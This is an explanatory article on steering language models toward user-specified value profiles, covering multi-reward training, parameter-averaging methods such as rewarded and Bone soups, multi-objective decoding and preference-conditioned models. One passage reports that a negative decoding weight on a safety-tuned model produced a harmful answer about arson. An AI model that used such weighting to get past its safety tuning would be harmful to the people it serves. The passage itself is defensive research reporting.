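# Training and steering language models to follow user-specified value profiles

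## Value profiles and the points at which they enter a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies offer these models as general assistants, and people ask them questions on which sensible people disagree, such as whether to move an ageing parent into care, how much a country should spend on defence, or whether to quit a secure job. Even a carefully worded answer nearly always favours some values over others. If the user has not requested a particular emphasis, the answer reflects the model's default values, which come from its training and apply to every user.

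Steering replaces those defaults for one request or conversation. A value profile specifies which values an answer should express and how strongly. It can be a set of numbers, a written description or a persona, which is a character or kind of person the model is told to answer as. Steerability is how far and how accurately the model's behaviour moves toward the profile. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named the aim of making models steerable in this way steerable pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*.

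### Where default values come from

Developers first train a network on a very large body of documents to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

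In the classic version of this second stage the comparisons go into a reward model, a separate network that gives each request $x$ and answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The developers fit it so that the preferred answer of each pair tends to get the higher score. They then train the assistant, written $\pi$ for the probabilities it gives to possible answers, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

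This is the average score of the answers the model writes, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to score well.

The formula has only one $r$, which is fitted to all raters' comparisons. Suppose a request has two reasonable answers, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A while 40 per cent prefer B. The usual fitting rule turns that split into a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. At the optimum of the objective, the model's odds of giving A rather than B equal the starting odds times $e^{0.41/\beta}$. With even starting odds and $\beta=0.1$, the model gives A about 98 per cent of the time. Real training rarely reaches the optimum, so the exact figure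 means little, but a modest majority among raters can lead the model to give the majority's answer almost every time.

Sorensen and colleagues object that this method treats human variation as noise. They also compared several models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions before and after alignment training. For Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the distance between the model's distribution of answers and that of American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, on a measure where zero means identical. The distance rose for nearly all the models they tested.

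Supervised fine-tuning may change a model's values more than the reward does. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training and put 550 value-laden questions to each copy. GPT-4o then classified each answer's stance on its topic as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. When a small Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. When the same starting model was fine-tuned on the synthetic instruction set Alpaca, it hardly moved toward neutrality, and the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15.

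Preference optimisation on a standard dataset had much less effect, because the chosen and rejected answers in each pair mostly expressed the same values. Even so, one of the three algorithms raised the supportive stance on climate change by 0.27. When the researchers built pairs that differed in values, preference optimisation could reshape the model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat produces neutral models because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which itself tended to be neutral. If so, a model can inherit a default value from an older one without anyone having chosen it.

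A developer who wants to serve people with different priorities could train a separate model for each of them. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, reject this as too expensive to scale because each new set of priorities would require another training run. When asking whether to invest in nuclear power, for example, an economist may want an answer that weighs construction costs against the speed of decarbonisation, while someone who works on environmental justice wants to know who will live next to the plant. One model that can give either answer on request would save a good deal of training, but someone would still have to decide which profiles it should refuse.

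### Schwartz's ten values

Several of the steering experiments describe value profiles in terms taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He distinguishes ten values by the motive behind each and arranges them in a circle. The circle starts with self-direction (independent thought and action), followed by stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources) and security (safety and stability). Conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others) and tradition (respect for inherited customs) share the next position. Then come benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), which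 is next to self-direction.

Neighbouring values on the circle have similar motives, and the further apart two values are, the more their motives conflict. People often pursue power and achievement through the same actions, whereas pursuing novelty tends to undermine old customs. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations, although individuals differ widely in which values they rank highest.

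People do hold opposed values, but Schwartz (2022) observes that they pursue them through different acts at different times, not in a single act. A recommendation is a single act, or close to one, so a profile that puts both self-direction and tradition at the top leaves little room for anything except a compromise. Schwartz's circle of values also makes it harder to interpret side effects, which are changes in behaviour not specified in the profile. If steering a model toward tradition also raises conformity, the method may be imprecise, or the two values may be closely related. Schwartz's evidence comes from people, and whether a language model's answers follow the same pattern is a separate empirical question.

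### One request under two profiles

Suppose a user's parents expect her to take over the family's hardware shop, but she has a job offer in another city and wants advice. Under a profile that stresses self-direction, the answer might start with what she wants from her working life, treat her parents' disappointment as real but survivable, and suggest that she accept the job and help them find a manager. Under a profile that stresses tradition, it might start with what three generations have built and propose a trial year in the shop before she decides. The facts about notice periods or the tax on transferring a business should be the same in both answers. The profile changes which considerations come first, how much space they get, and which option the advice favors.

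Without a profile, the answer would probably look more like the first. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) found that three open models favoured self-direction over security, which is close to tradition on the circle, in scenarios that included leaving a stable job for a freer one. They estimated this from the models' internal states using a moderately accurate classifier, so the result is better evidence that the models lean towards self-direction than of how strongly they do.

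Now suppose that a developer has two reward models, $r_1$ for self-direction and $r_2$ for tradition. Preference weights are non-negative numbers $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that sum to one and say how much each objective counts. The training objective becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

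Setting $w=(1,0)$ recovers the single-reward objective, with self-direction as the reward. Four possible answers to the user, with scores invented for the example, show how other settings trade off the two rewards.

| Answer | Self-direction | Tradition | Total at $w=(0.8,\,0.2)$ | Total at $w=(0.5,\,0.5)$ | Total at $w=(0.2,\,0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Take the job | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.55 | 0.34 |
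| B. Take the job, remain a part-owner | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | **0.65** | 0.62 |
| C. Give the shop a trial year | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 | **0.78** |
| D. List pros and cons, recommend nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Answer D is worse than B on both values, so nobody who cares only about these two values has a reason to choose it. Among A, B and C, an answer that is better on one value is worse on the other. These three answers make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The preference weights determine which of the three is selected, moving from A to B to C as the weight shifts toward tradition. On some fronts, however, there are points that a weighted sum never selects, whatever the weights.

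All of this assumes that a gain in self-direction can offset a loss of tradition at some rate. Sorensen and colleagues point out that many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values deny this, and anyone who agrees with those philosophers has reason to distrust the last three columns.

### The same profile as numbers, description and persona

A profile that leans toward tradition can be written as preference weights, such as 0.3 for self-direction and 0.7 for tradition. The weights are exact, so a developer can shift them by 0.05 and check whether the model's behavior changes. But because they sum to one, they express only the relative importance of each value. A user who cares passionately about both values gets the same (0.5, 0.5) as a user who is mildly interested in both. The weights also cover only values for which someone has built a reward model or another means of control,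 and they cannot express conditions.

A value profile written as a description can include conditions, as in this example: "Give most weight to the family's customs and to what earlier generations built. Take her own wishes seriously, but let them decide the matter only if the shop is failing." Two numerical weights can't express that last condition, but the description doesn't specify exactly how much weight each value gets. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) note in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* that a preference such as (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) has no natural expression as a single instruction. A user can type the numbers into a prompt, but there is little reason to expect an ordinary model to associate 0.7 with a definite degree of emphasis. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) use an intermediate form, a list of named values that each have their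 own intensity. The intensities need not sum to one, so two users with the same relative priorities can have different profiles if one holds those values more strongly.

Written as a persona, the profile could be "Answer as a third-generation shopkeeper in a small town who runs the business his grandfather opened." This mentions no values, so the model has to supply them from what it learned about such people in training. A persona can therefore be short and still cover questions that its writer never thought of. The model also adds a good deal that nobody requested, perhaps a manner of speaking, a view of politics, or an opinion about whether daughters should inherit shops. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes risk stereotyping the people they stand for. For example, the model might assume that the shopkeeper wants his children to take over the business, though many third-generation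 shopkeepers have told theirs to leave it.

### Four points of entry

A value profile can enter a model at four points, which require quite different levels of access to the model. The profile's form does not determine which point is used.

The parameters are the numbers inside the network that are set during training. A developer can train a copy of the model for one profile, average the parameters of several such copies, or train a single model to take the profile as an input. Each method requires training data, computing power, and either the parameters themselves or a seller who offers fine-tuning as a service. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) treats access to the model as one factor that determines which training methods are possible. The computing power needed can be modest. For example, He and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card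 by training a small set of added parameters.

The other three points leave the parameters as they are, so the profile can change from one request to the next. The input text is the easiest to reach. A developer writes the profile into the system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation that tells the model how to behave, and the model processes it along with the user's text. Anyone who controls the system prompt can do this, including the customer of a closed commercial system. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two drawbacks, the limit on how much text a model can take in and the extra computation that a complicated profile requires. The input text can also contain a numerical profile. He et al. put the preference weights before the user's request, which works because they had trained the model on requests in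 that format.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes text. To steer them, a researcher typically runs the model on many questions twice, once with a prompt that stresses a value and once with a neutral prompt. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a direction $d$, called a steering vector. During generation, the researcher replaces the activations $h$ at some layer with $h+\alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researcher must be able to read and change activations while the model runs, which in practice requires an open model on hardware they control. For this reason, Liscio and colleagues ran local copies of the models they steered.

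When a model is steered toward several values at once, the directions interfere with each other. Pan and colleagues found that steering vectors for four values in answers about climate policy overlapped heavily, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.85 (1 would mean the same direction). At a similarity of 0.7, a push of strength 1 toward one value is also a push of 0.7 toward the other. They correct for this by subtracting the overlap in advance, replacing the requested strengths $w$ with $G^{-1}w$, where $G$ is the matrix of similarities between the directions. For two directions with similarity 0.7 and a request for strength 1 on the first value only, this means adding 1.96 times the first direction and subtracting 1.37 times the second. The net push is then 1 along the first direction and 0 along the second.

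Judges compared steered and unsteered answers from a small Llama model to 200 questions. They picked the steered answer as stronger on the requested value 55.2 per cent of the time without the correction and 56.8 per cent with it. On values that nobody had requested, the correction lowered the figure from 49.4 to 42.9 per cent, so it mostly reduced side effects. The steering itself remained weak, since 50 per cent would mean no effect.

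The last point of entry is the logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before they are converted to probabilities. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* describes methods that combine these token-level predictions from several models, each trained for a different objective. Suppose that the answer to the shopkeeper's daughter has reached the words "you should", and that the next token can only be "leave" or "stay". A model trained for self-direction scores them 2 and 0, and a model trained for tradition scores them 0 and 2. Preference weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give combined scores of 1.4 and 0.6, which make the probability of "leave" about 69 per cent. The procedure then repeats for the next token. It needs no access to activations, but it needs the scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, so it cannot be used with a service that returns only finished text. The models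 must also divide text into the same tokens, and there must be enough computing power to run all of them side by side.

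## Rewarded soups: averaging models trained on different rewards

Training a separate model for each choice of preference weights takes 11 runs to cover two objectives in steps of 0.1, and 66 to cover three. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed training only one model per reward, then averaging the models' parameters to get the trade-offs in between. The language models it used are now several generations old, but researchers still use the method as a baseline, and later work has shown fairly precisely where averaging fails.

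### From one starting model to a family of models

The developer takes a model that has finished pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and makes one copy of it per reward. Reinforcement learning then trains each copy on its own reward, with everything else the same. The results are $n$ specialist models with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$. When a user asks for a trade-off, the developer computes

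$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\theta_i,$$

where the merging coefficients $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. The simplest choice is to set them equal to the user's preference weights. If some parameter is 0.20 in the self-direction model and 0.40 in the tradition model, preference weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give it the value 0.34. The merge needs no further training and yields an ordinary model that costs no more to run than one specialist. Alternatively, the developer can try several sets of coefficients on sample prompts and keep the set that scores best on the user's weighted reward.

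### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch generally fails, because very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. The query and key matrices in a language model's attention layer affect its output only through their product, so flipping the sign of every number in both leaves the output unchanged. But evenly averaging a model that has the original matrices with one that has the flipped ones sets both matrices to zero.

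Models fine-tuned from the same starting point mostly escape this problem, because training moves them only a short distance. The property that makes averaging work is linear mode connectivity: performance stays high along the whole straight line between two sets of parameters. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) defines it by the absence of a loss barrier, meaning a point on the line where the loss is significantly higher than at the worse of the two ends. Rame and colleagues need something stronger. They require that, for every reward $R_k$,

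$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,R_k(\theta_i).$$

Suppose one model scores 0.9 on tradition and the other scores 0.2. Their equally weighted average must then score at least 0.55, whereas having no barrier would only require it to score at least 0.2.

Rame and colleagues call this inequality a working hypothesis, since nobody has proved it for real networks. Their partial explanation is that when two sets of parameters are close together, the averaged model's predictions nearly equal the average of the two models' predictions, with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance. Long training might move the models too far apart for this approximation to hold, but doubling the number of training steps did no evident harm in the two tasks where they tried it.

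A shared starting point isn't always enough for averaging to work. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolates between versions of one model that were fine-tuned for mathematics with different algorithms. On two of the paths, the error on correct answers changed steadily. On the path toward a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, the error rose sharply beyond the midpoint. The measure exaggerates the rise because that model writes longer solutions, but the researchers still conclude that the averaged models fail. Rewarded soups keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the reward, which probably helps. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) similarly argues that a long shared training history makes averaging more plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is safe for any given pair of models.

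### The 2023 experiments

For the language experiments, Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7b, an open model from Meta that they had first tuned to follow instructions. In two tasks the model summarised Reuters news stories or Reddit posts, and one reward model scored completeness while the other scored faithfulness to the source. The remaining tasks were technical questions, film reviews and general assistance. As a baseline, they trained separate models on weighted sums of the same rewards, with a range of weightings for the summaries and equal weights for the other tasks.

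As the merging coefficient moved from 0 to 1, the averaged models' scores traced a curve above the straight line between the two specialists' scores, as the inequality requires. The curve also passed through the point reached by training on an equal mix. To compare whole curves, the researchers measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Averaging, with two training runs, did about as well as separate training, which took many. It scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit.

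One news story was about mobs in Malawi that had killed people they suspected of being vampires. The completeness specialist's summary included the killings and the no-go zones declared by the United Nations and the American embassy. As the coefficient moved toward faithfulness, the summaries stayed grammatical but lost detail, until the last one mentioned only violence, panic and death.

These tests are easier than many value profiles would be. The summaries were at most 32 tokens long, and outside summarisation the reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate, differing mainly in architecture and training. The same paper's tests on images and movement give some idea of what happens when rewards conflict. Averaging beat separate training for image generation with two aesthetic scores, but results worsened when the researchers added a reward that conflicted with image quality.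 For a simulated walking figure, separate training on an equal mix of a risky and a cautious reward did slightly better than averaging. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) later reported a similar curve above the straight line for models that generate traffic scenarios. Rame and colleagues expect less favourable results when rewards are fully antagonistic, because the specialists would end up further apart. Self-direction and tradition, on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, could be such a pair.

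### Personalized Soups and opposed styles

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) chose three pairs of contradictory preferences: answers suited to an elementary school pupil or only to a PhD student in the field, concise or exhaustive answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. GPT-4 chose between pairs of answers according to each of the six preferences, and the researchers used its choices to train reward models and then six versions of Tulu-7B, an open model built on LLaMA. A simulated user picks one preference from each pair, which makes eight combinations, and the method averages the three matching models. It never averages models trained on opposite preferences, such as friendly and unfriendly, so the experiment tests whether different traits can be combined but not whether opposed ones can be balanced.

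Jang and colleagues compared six methods on 50 prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the soups won an average of 55.2 per cent of their decided comparisons, the best result of the six. The original model with the three preferences written into its prompt won 51.7 per cent. Human judges preferred a single model trained on all eight combinations, which averaged 58.7 per cent to the soups' 55.3 and won 56.2 per cent of direct comparisons with them. The researchers had also used the 50 test prompts to choose which saved copies of the models to keep, so all the trained models may look somewhat better than they are.

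The soups' practical advantage is that they are easy to extend. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of combinations doubled to 16. They had to retrain the joint model on all 16, but the soups needed only two new specialists. GPT-4 favoured the soups in 59 per cent of decided comparisons. With ten pairs of preferences, a developer would train 20 specialists to cover 1,024 combinations.

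### A model with one parameter

The averaging step can go wrong even when linear mode connectivity holds. Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and the rewards $R_1=-\theta^2$ and $R_2=-(\theta-1)^2$. The specialists are $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$. If a user puts preference weight $w$ on $R_2$, the weighted reward is

$$-(1-w)\,\theta^2-w\,(\theta-1)^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $\theta=w$. Averaging gives $(1-w)\cdot 0+w\cdot 1=w$, so it finds the exact optimum for every weighting.

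If $R_2$ is instead $-4(\theta-1)^2$, the specialists' parameters stay the same and averaging still gives $\theta=w$, but the optimum moves to $\theta=4w/(1+3w)$. At equal weights, the optimum is $\theta=0.8$, with a weighted reward of −0.40, while averaging gives $\theta=0.5$, with a weighted reward of −0.625. That averaged value is optimal for a user who puts a weight of only 0.2 on $R_2$.

Rame and colleagues prove that some average of the specialists is always optimal when, as here, each reward is quadratic and equally curved in all directions. The optimal coefficients are proportional to each preference weight times the curvature of its reward. In the example, their ratio is $0.5\times1$ to $0.5\times4$, so the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. The loss therefore comes from using the preference weights directly as merging coefficients.

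Sliding the coefficient from 0 to 1 still reaches every point on the Pareto front in this example. A measure of the whole front would therefore score the method as perfect, even though the user who asked for equal weights received the wrong point. How wrong that point is depends on whether the factor of four means that departures from the second value really matter four times as much, or merely that its reward model uses larger numbers. In the latter case, averaging is arguably right to ignore the factor.

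With many parameters, the ratio between the two rewards' curvatures can vary across parameters, and then no single coefficient is best for all of them. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss, assuming that the rewards are quadratic and the parameters don't interact. Suppose each specialist beats the other by the same margin on its own reward. At equal weights, the best single coefficient then loses at most about 3 per cent of that margin if the curvatures never differ by more than a factor of two, and at most about 17 per cent if they differ by up to a factor of ten.

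### Bone Soups: training the specialists on mixtures

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate the problem with two parameters and the rewards

$$R_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad R_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The specialists are at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. With equal reward weights, the optimum is $(2,-0.6)$, where the weighted reward is −2.6. Averaging the specialists evenly gives $(2,0)$, where the reward is −3.5. Better coefficients raise it only to about −2.86, the best score on the line between the specialists, because the optimal $x$ requires an even average and the optimal $y$ requires one weighted toward the second specialist.

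Their solution is to train each model on a mixture of the rewards in which one reward has the largest share. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the two models in the example end up at about $(1.8,-0.45)$ and $(2.2,-0.71)$. Averaging them equally gives a score of −2.601, almost exactly the optimum. For other preference weights $w$, the method uses the merging coefficients that reproduce $w$ from the training mixtures, $\lambda=B^{-1}w$, where each column of $B$ is one model's mixture. For example, a user who wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the first model.

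Users with extreme preferences can get a worse model. If someone cares only about $R_1$, the formula gives coefficients of 3 and −2, which lie far outside the segment between the models. In the example, the resulting point is about $(1,0.06)$, where $R_1$ is −0.87, while an ordinary specialist would score the maximum of 0. Raising the dominant share to 0.8 reduces the coefficients to 1.33 and −0.33. Extrapolating beyond the trained models can work in practice. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes extending the line through two code-writing models, which continued their trade-off past what either training run had reached. However, linear mode connectivity concerns only the segment between the models.

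Xie and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2 7B, after short trial runs to choose a dominant share of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region of reward space that a front covers (higher is better). For helpfulness against harmlessness, it was 1.24 with Bone Soups and 1.06 with rewarded soups. The score for reward at the requested preference weights, which reflects the error in the one-parameter example, was 2.11 with Bone Soups and 1.70 with rewarded soups. Bone Soups also scored higher in the other trade-offs they tested, including three in question answering with a smaller model. Some of the gain may come from an extra step that pushes each merged model further from its starting point. All the scores came from reward models or GPT-4, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference.

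### Mixing predictions instead of parameters

Shi and colleagues keep the single-reward specialists and combine their predictions. Their method, multi-objective decoding, adds the specialists' logits, weighted by preference, as in the choice between "leave" and "stay" for the shopkeeper's daughter. This is the same as multiplying the specialists' probabilities for the next token, each raised to the power of that specialist's preference weight.

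The rule follows from the standard training objective. With penalty strength $\beta$ and starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the ideal specialist for reward $r_i$ gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}$. Since the preference weights sum to one,

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big),$$

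and the right-hand side is the ideal model for the weighted sum. The curvature of the rewards plays no part. The identity applies to whole answers and fully trained specialists, however, so choosing one token at a time is only an approximation. Shi and colleagues also prove that, with the same penalty, there are cases in which no average of the specialists' parameters is optimal.

In their test with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8 per cent more reward than rewarded soups. Xie and colleagues later found a much smaller difference between the two methods. For helpfulness and harmlessness, decoding had a hypervolume of 1.08 and the soups 1.06. For helpfulness and humour, the soups had the higher hypervolume, at 1.12 to decoding's 1.09. The theoretical advantage of decoding may therefore make little difference in practice.

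Decoding also works with negative weights. Shi and colleagues combined a model tuned for better answers, weighted 5, with one tuned for safer answers, weighted −4, and asked a question about arson. Decoding with these weights produced a harmful answer, while a soup with the same weights repeated a single word. A negative weight can thus make a safety-tuned model contribute to harmful answers, so a developer who lets users set the weights should check that none are negative.

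*Merge and Guide* (2025) combines both approaches. It first merges models into a base model suited to the user's preferences. It then merges several value models, which estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, into a single model that guides the choice of tokens.

### Storage, running costs and a 2026 retest

The methods differ in what the developer must keep and run. The training times below are for Llama 2 7B, trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, and come from *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026).

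| Method | Models trained and stored for $n$ objectives | Models run for each token | What the models must share | GPU hours for two objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | One per weighting | 1 | Nothing | 101.9 for eleven weightings |
| Rewarded soups | $n$ | 1 | Architecture and starting model | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | $n$, plus short trial runs | 1 | Architecture and starting model | At least 18.8 |
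| Multi-objective decoding | $n$ | $n$ | Division of text into tokens | Not reported |

Personalized Soups need the same resources to run as rewarded soups, with one stored model per preference. A soup takes little compute to run once the developer has merged it, but two users with different preference weights need two different merges. Combining the specialists during decoding instead allows the weights to change at any moment, but every specialist has to stay in memory. At two bytes per parameter, three seven-billion-parameter models occupy 42 gigabytes, compared with 14 for one. The specialists need considerably less memory if they differ only in small sets of added parameters, because they can then share one copy of the base model.

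Lee and colleagues ran the comparison to test their own method, a single model that takes the preference weights in its prompt. The model took 8.95 GPU hours to train and had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives in their main comparison. On humour against helpfulness, Bone Soups produced a comparable front, but its performance was sensitive to the choice of dominant share. Lee and colleagues attribute their advantage to training directly on intermediate preferences, whereas soups and multi-objective decoding cover those preferences after training, by combining models trained at a few fixed weightings.

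## One Model for All: training a single model that takes preference weights as input

A developer can train one model directly on intermediate trade-offs by including the preference weights in its input. The resulting preference-conditioned policy, $\pi(y\mid x,w)$, gives the probability of answer $y$ to request $x$ under weights $w$.

In a language model, $w$ can be text placed before the request. Training gives the weights meaning by making the reward depend on them. In the hardware-shop example, the advice to take the job earns the highest reward when the prompt gives self-direction a weight of 0.8, and the advice to try a trial year earns the highest reward when the prompt gives tradition a weight of 0.8. To score well under both prompts, the model must change its answer when the weights change.

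### From target scores to preference weights

The idea is older than language models; Lee and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning example from 2011. Early versions for language models used target scores instead of preference weights. SteerLM (Dong et al., 2023) fine-tuned a model on answers labelled with attribute scores, so that a user could request particular scores. Rewards-in-Context (Yang et al., 2024) did the same with scores from reward models. The training text contains a request, an answer and the answer's scores, and the model learns by imitation what an answer with those scores looks like. The developer then generates more answers, keeps the ones that score well and fine-tunes the model again.

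Under this scheme, a user who wants to weight tradition at 0.7 and self-direction at 0.3 needs a rule for converting those weights into target scores, which requires knowing the range of each reward. Imitation also ties the model closely to the reward models that labelled the data. When Lee and colleagues re-scored existing answers with reward models that no method had trained on, the Pareto front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside the fronts of the methods that used reinforcement learning.

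### The training loop

He et al. put the preference weights directly into the prompt and train the model with reinforcement learning, starting from Llama 2 7B after supervised fine-tuning. For each request in a batch, the algorithm draws one of eleven weight settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and places the numbers before the request with a marker for each reward. The model writes an answer, and each reward model scores it. The algorithm then estimates how much better the answer did on each objective than expected and uses these estimates to update the model's parameters.

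The adjustment increases the following quantity, in which $J_i$ is the usual training objective for reward $i$ and $\bar R_i$ is the average rescaled reward of the answers written under $w$:

$$c_1\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_iJ_i\;-\;c_2\,\max\Big(0,\;\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\bar R_i-w_i\big)^2-\phi\Big).$$

The left-hand term is the usual weighted sum. The right-hand term penalises the model when its rewards deviate from the preference weights by more than a tolerance $\phi$ of 0.1. He and colleagues add this penalty because they want control as well as high scores, and they say that a higher reward is not always a better outcome.

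Suppose the prompt gives weights of 0.3 for self-direction and 0.7 for tradition, and the model's answers currently receive average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The rewards exceed the weights by 0.6 and 0.1, so the mean squared error is 0.185 and the penalty applies. With $c_1=c_2=0.5$, the derivative of the training objective is $0.5\times0.3-0.5\times0.6=-0.15$ with respect to the self-direction reward and $0.5\times0.7-0.5\times0.1=0.30$ with respect to the tradition reward. The weighted sum alone would have raised both rewards. With the penalty, training lowers the self-direction reward even if that doesn't raise the tradition reward.

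The rescaling maps a reward equal to the running average to 1, and each standard deviation above or below the average adds or subtracts 0.5. A preference weight of 1 therefore corresponds to an average score, 0.5 to one standard deviation below average, and 0 to two below. Taken literally, the penalty never targets an above-average score, so any pressure to write better answers has to come from the weighted sum.

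He and colleagues adjust the coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ during training, using a rule from earlier work on multi-objective optimisation. The rule finds the shortest combination of the two gradients (the directions in which each term improves fastest). If that combination has length zero, neither term can improve without worsening the other, at least locally. Otherwise, a small step along it improves both. Calculating this exactly would require a separate pass back through the network for each objective, so they minimise an upper bound that uses only quantities the algorithm has already computed. This keeps the amount of computation close to that of training on a single reward.

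### Controllability and coverage

The main experiments paired helpfulness with either humour or harmlessness. "One Model for All" compared its model with rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a set of five models, each trained on one fixed weighted sum.

They measured controllability by ranking the settings twice, once by the preference weight on one reward and once by how far the model's average scores leaned toward that reward, and comparing the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. They also reported hypervolume and the average distance between the points on each front.

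| | Kendall's tau, humour / harmlessness | Hypervolume, humour / harmlessness | Average distance, humour / harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' model | 1.00 / 1.00 | 14.18 / 10.22 | 1.44 / 1.60 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 / 0.91 | 6.69 / 9.26 | 1.26 / 1.36 |
| Five separate models | 1.00 / 1.00 | 6.77 / 9.05 | 1.06 / 1.11 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.00 / 0.96 | 6.10 / 8.91 | 1.01 / 1.02 |

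He and colleagues claim that their model beats every baseline on tau, but the separate models tie with it on both pairs. The soups tie on one pair and score 0.96 on the other, which means only one of 55 comparisons was in the wrong order. A model whose answers barely change can also score 1, as long as the changes come in the right order. Tau doesn't measure whether a preference weight of 0.7 produces the right amount of tradition.

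The hypervolumes are better evidence for the method. Its lead is large for humour and about 10 per cent for harmlessness. The comparison with the separate models is somewhat unfair, because five points usually cover less of the reward space than eleven.

The model also handled preference weights not used in training. On four random groups of new settings, tau was 1.00 for both pairs of objectives, while Rewards-in-Context ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. These were all interpolations, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because the training settings included both extremes. With three objectives (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour), the average tau across eleven settings fell to 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. Tau for helpfulness was 0.51, so roughly three in four pairs of settings were in the right order.

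He and colleagues then removed each of the objective's two terms in turn, using a Qwen2.5 model with harmlessness and helpfulness as the two preferences. With both terms, tau was 0.96 and the hypervolume 10.9. Without the penalty, tau fell to 0.56 and the hypervolume to 6.3. With only the penalty, tau was 0.02 and the hypervolume 1.9, so the penalty did not provide the intended control by itself.

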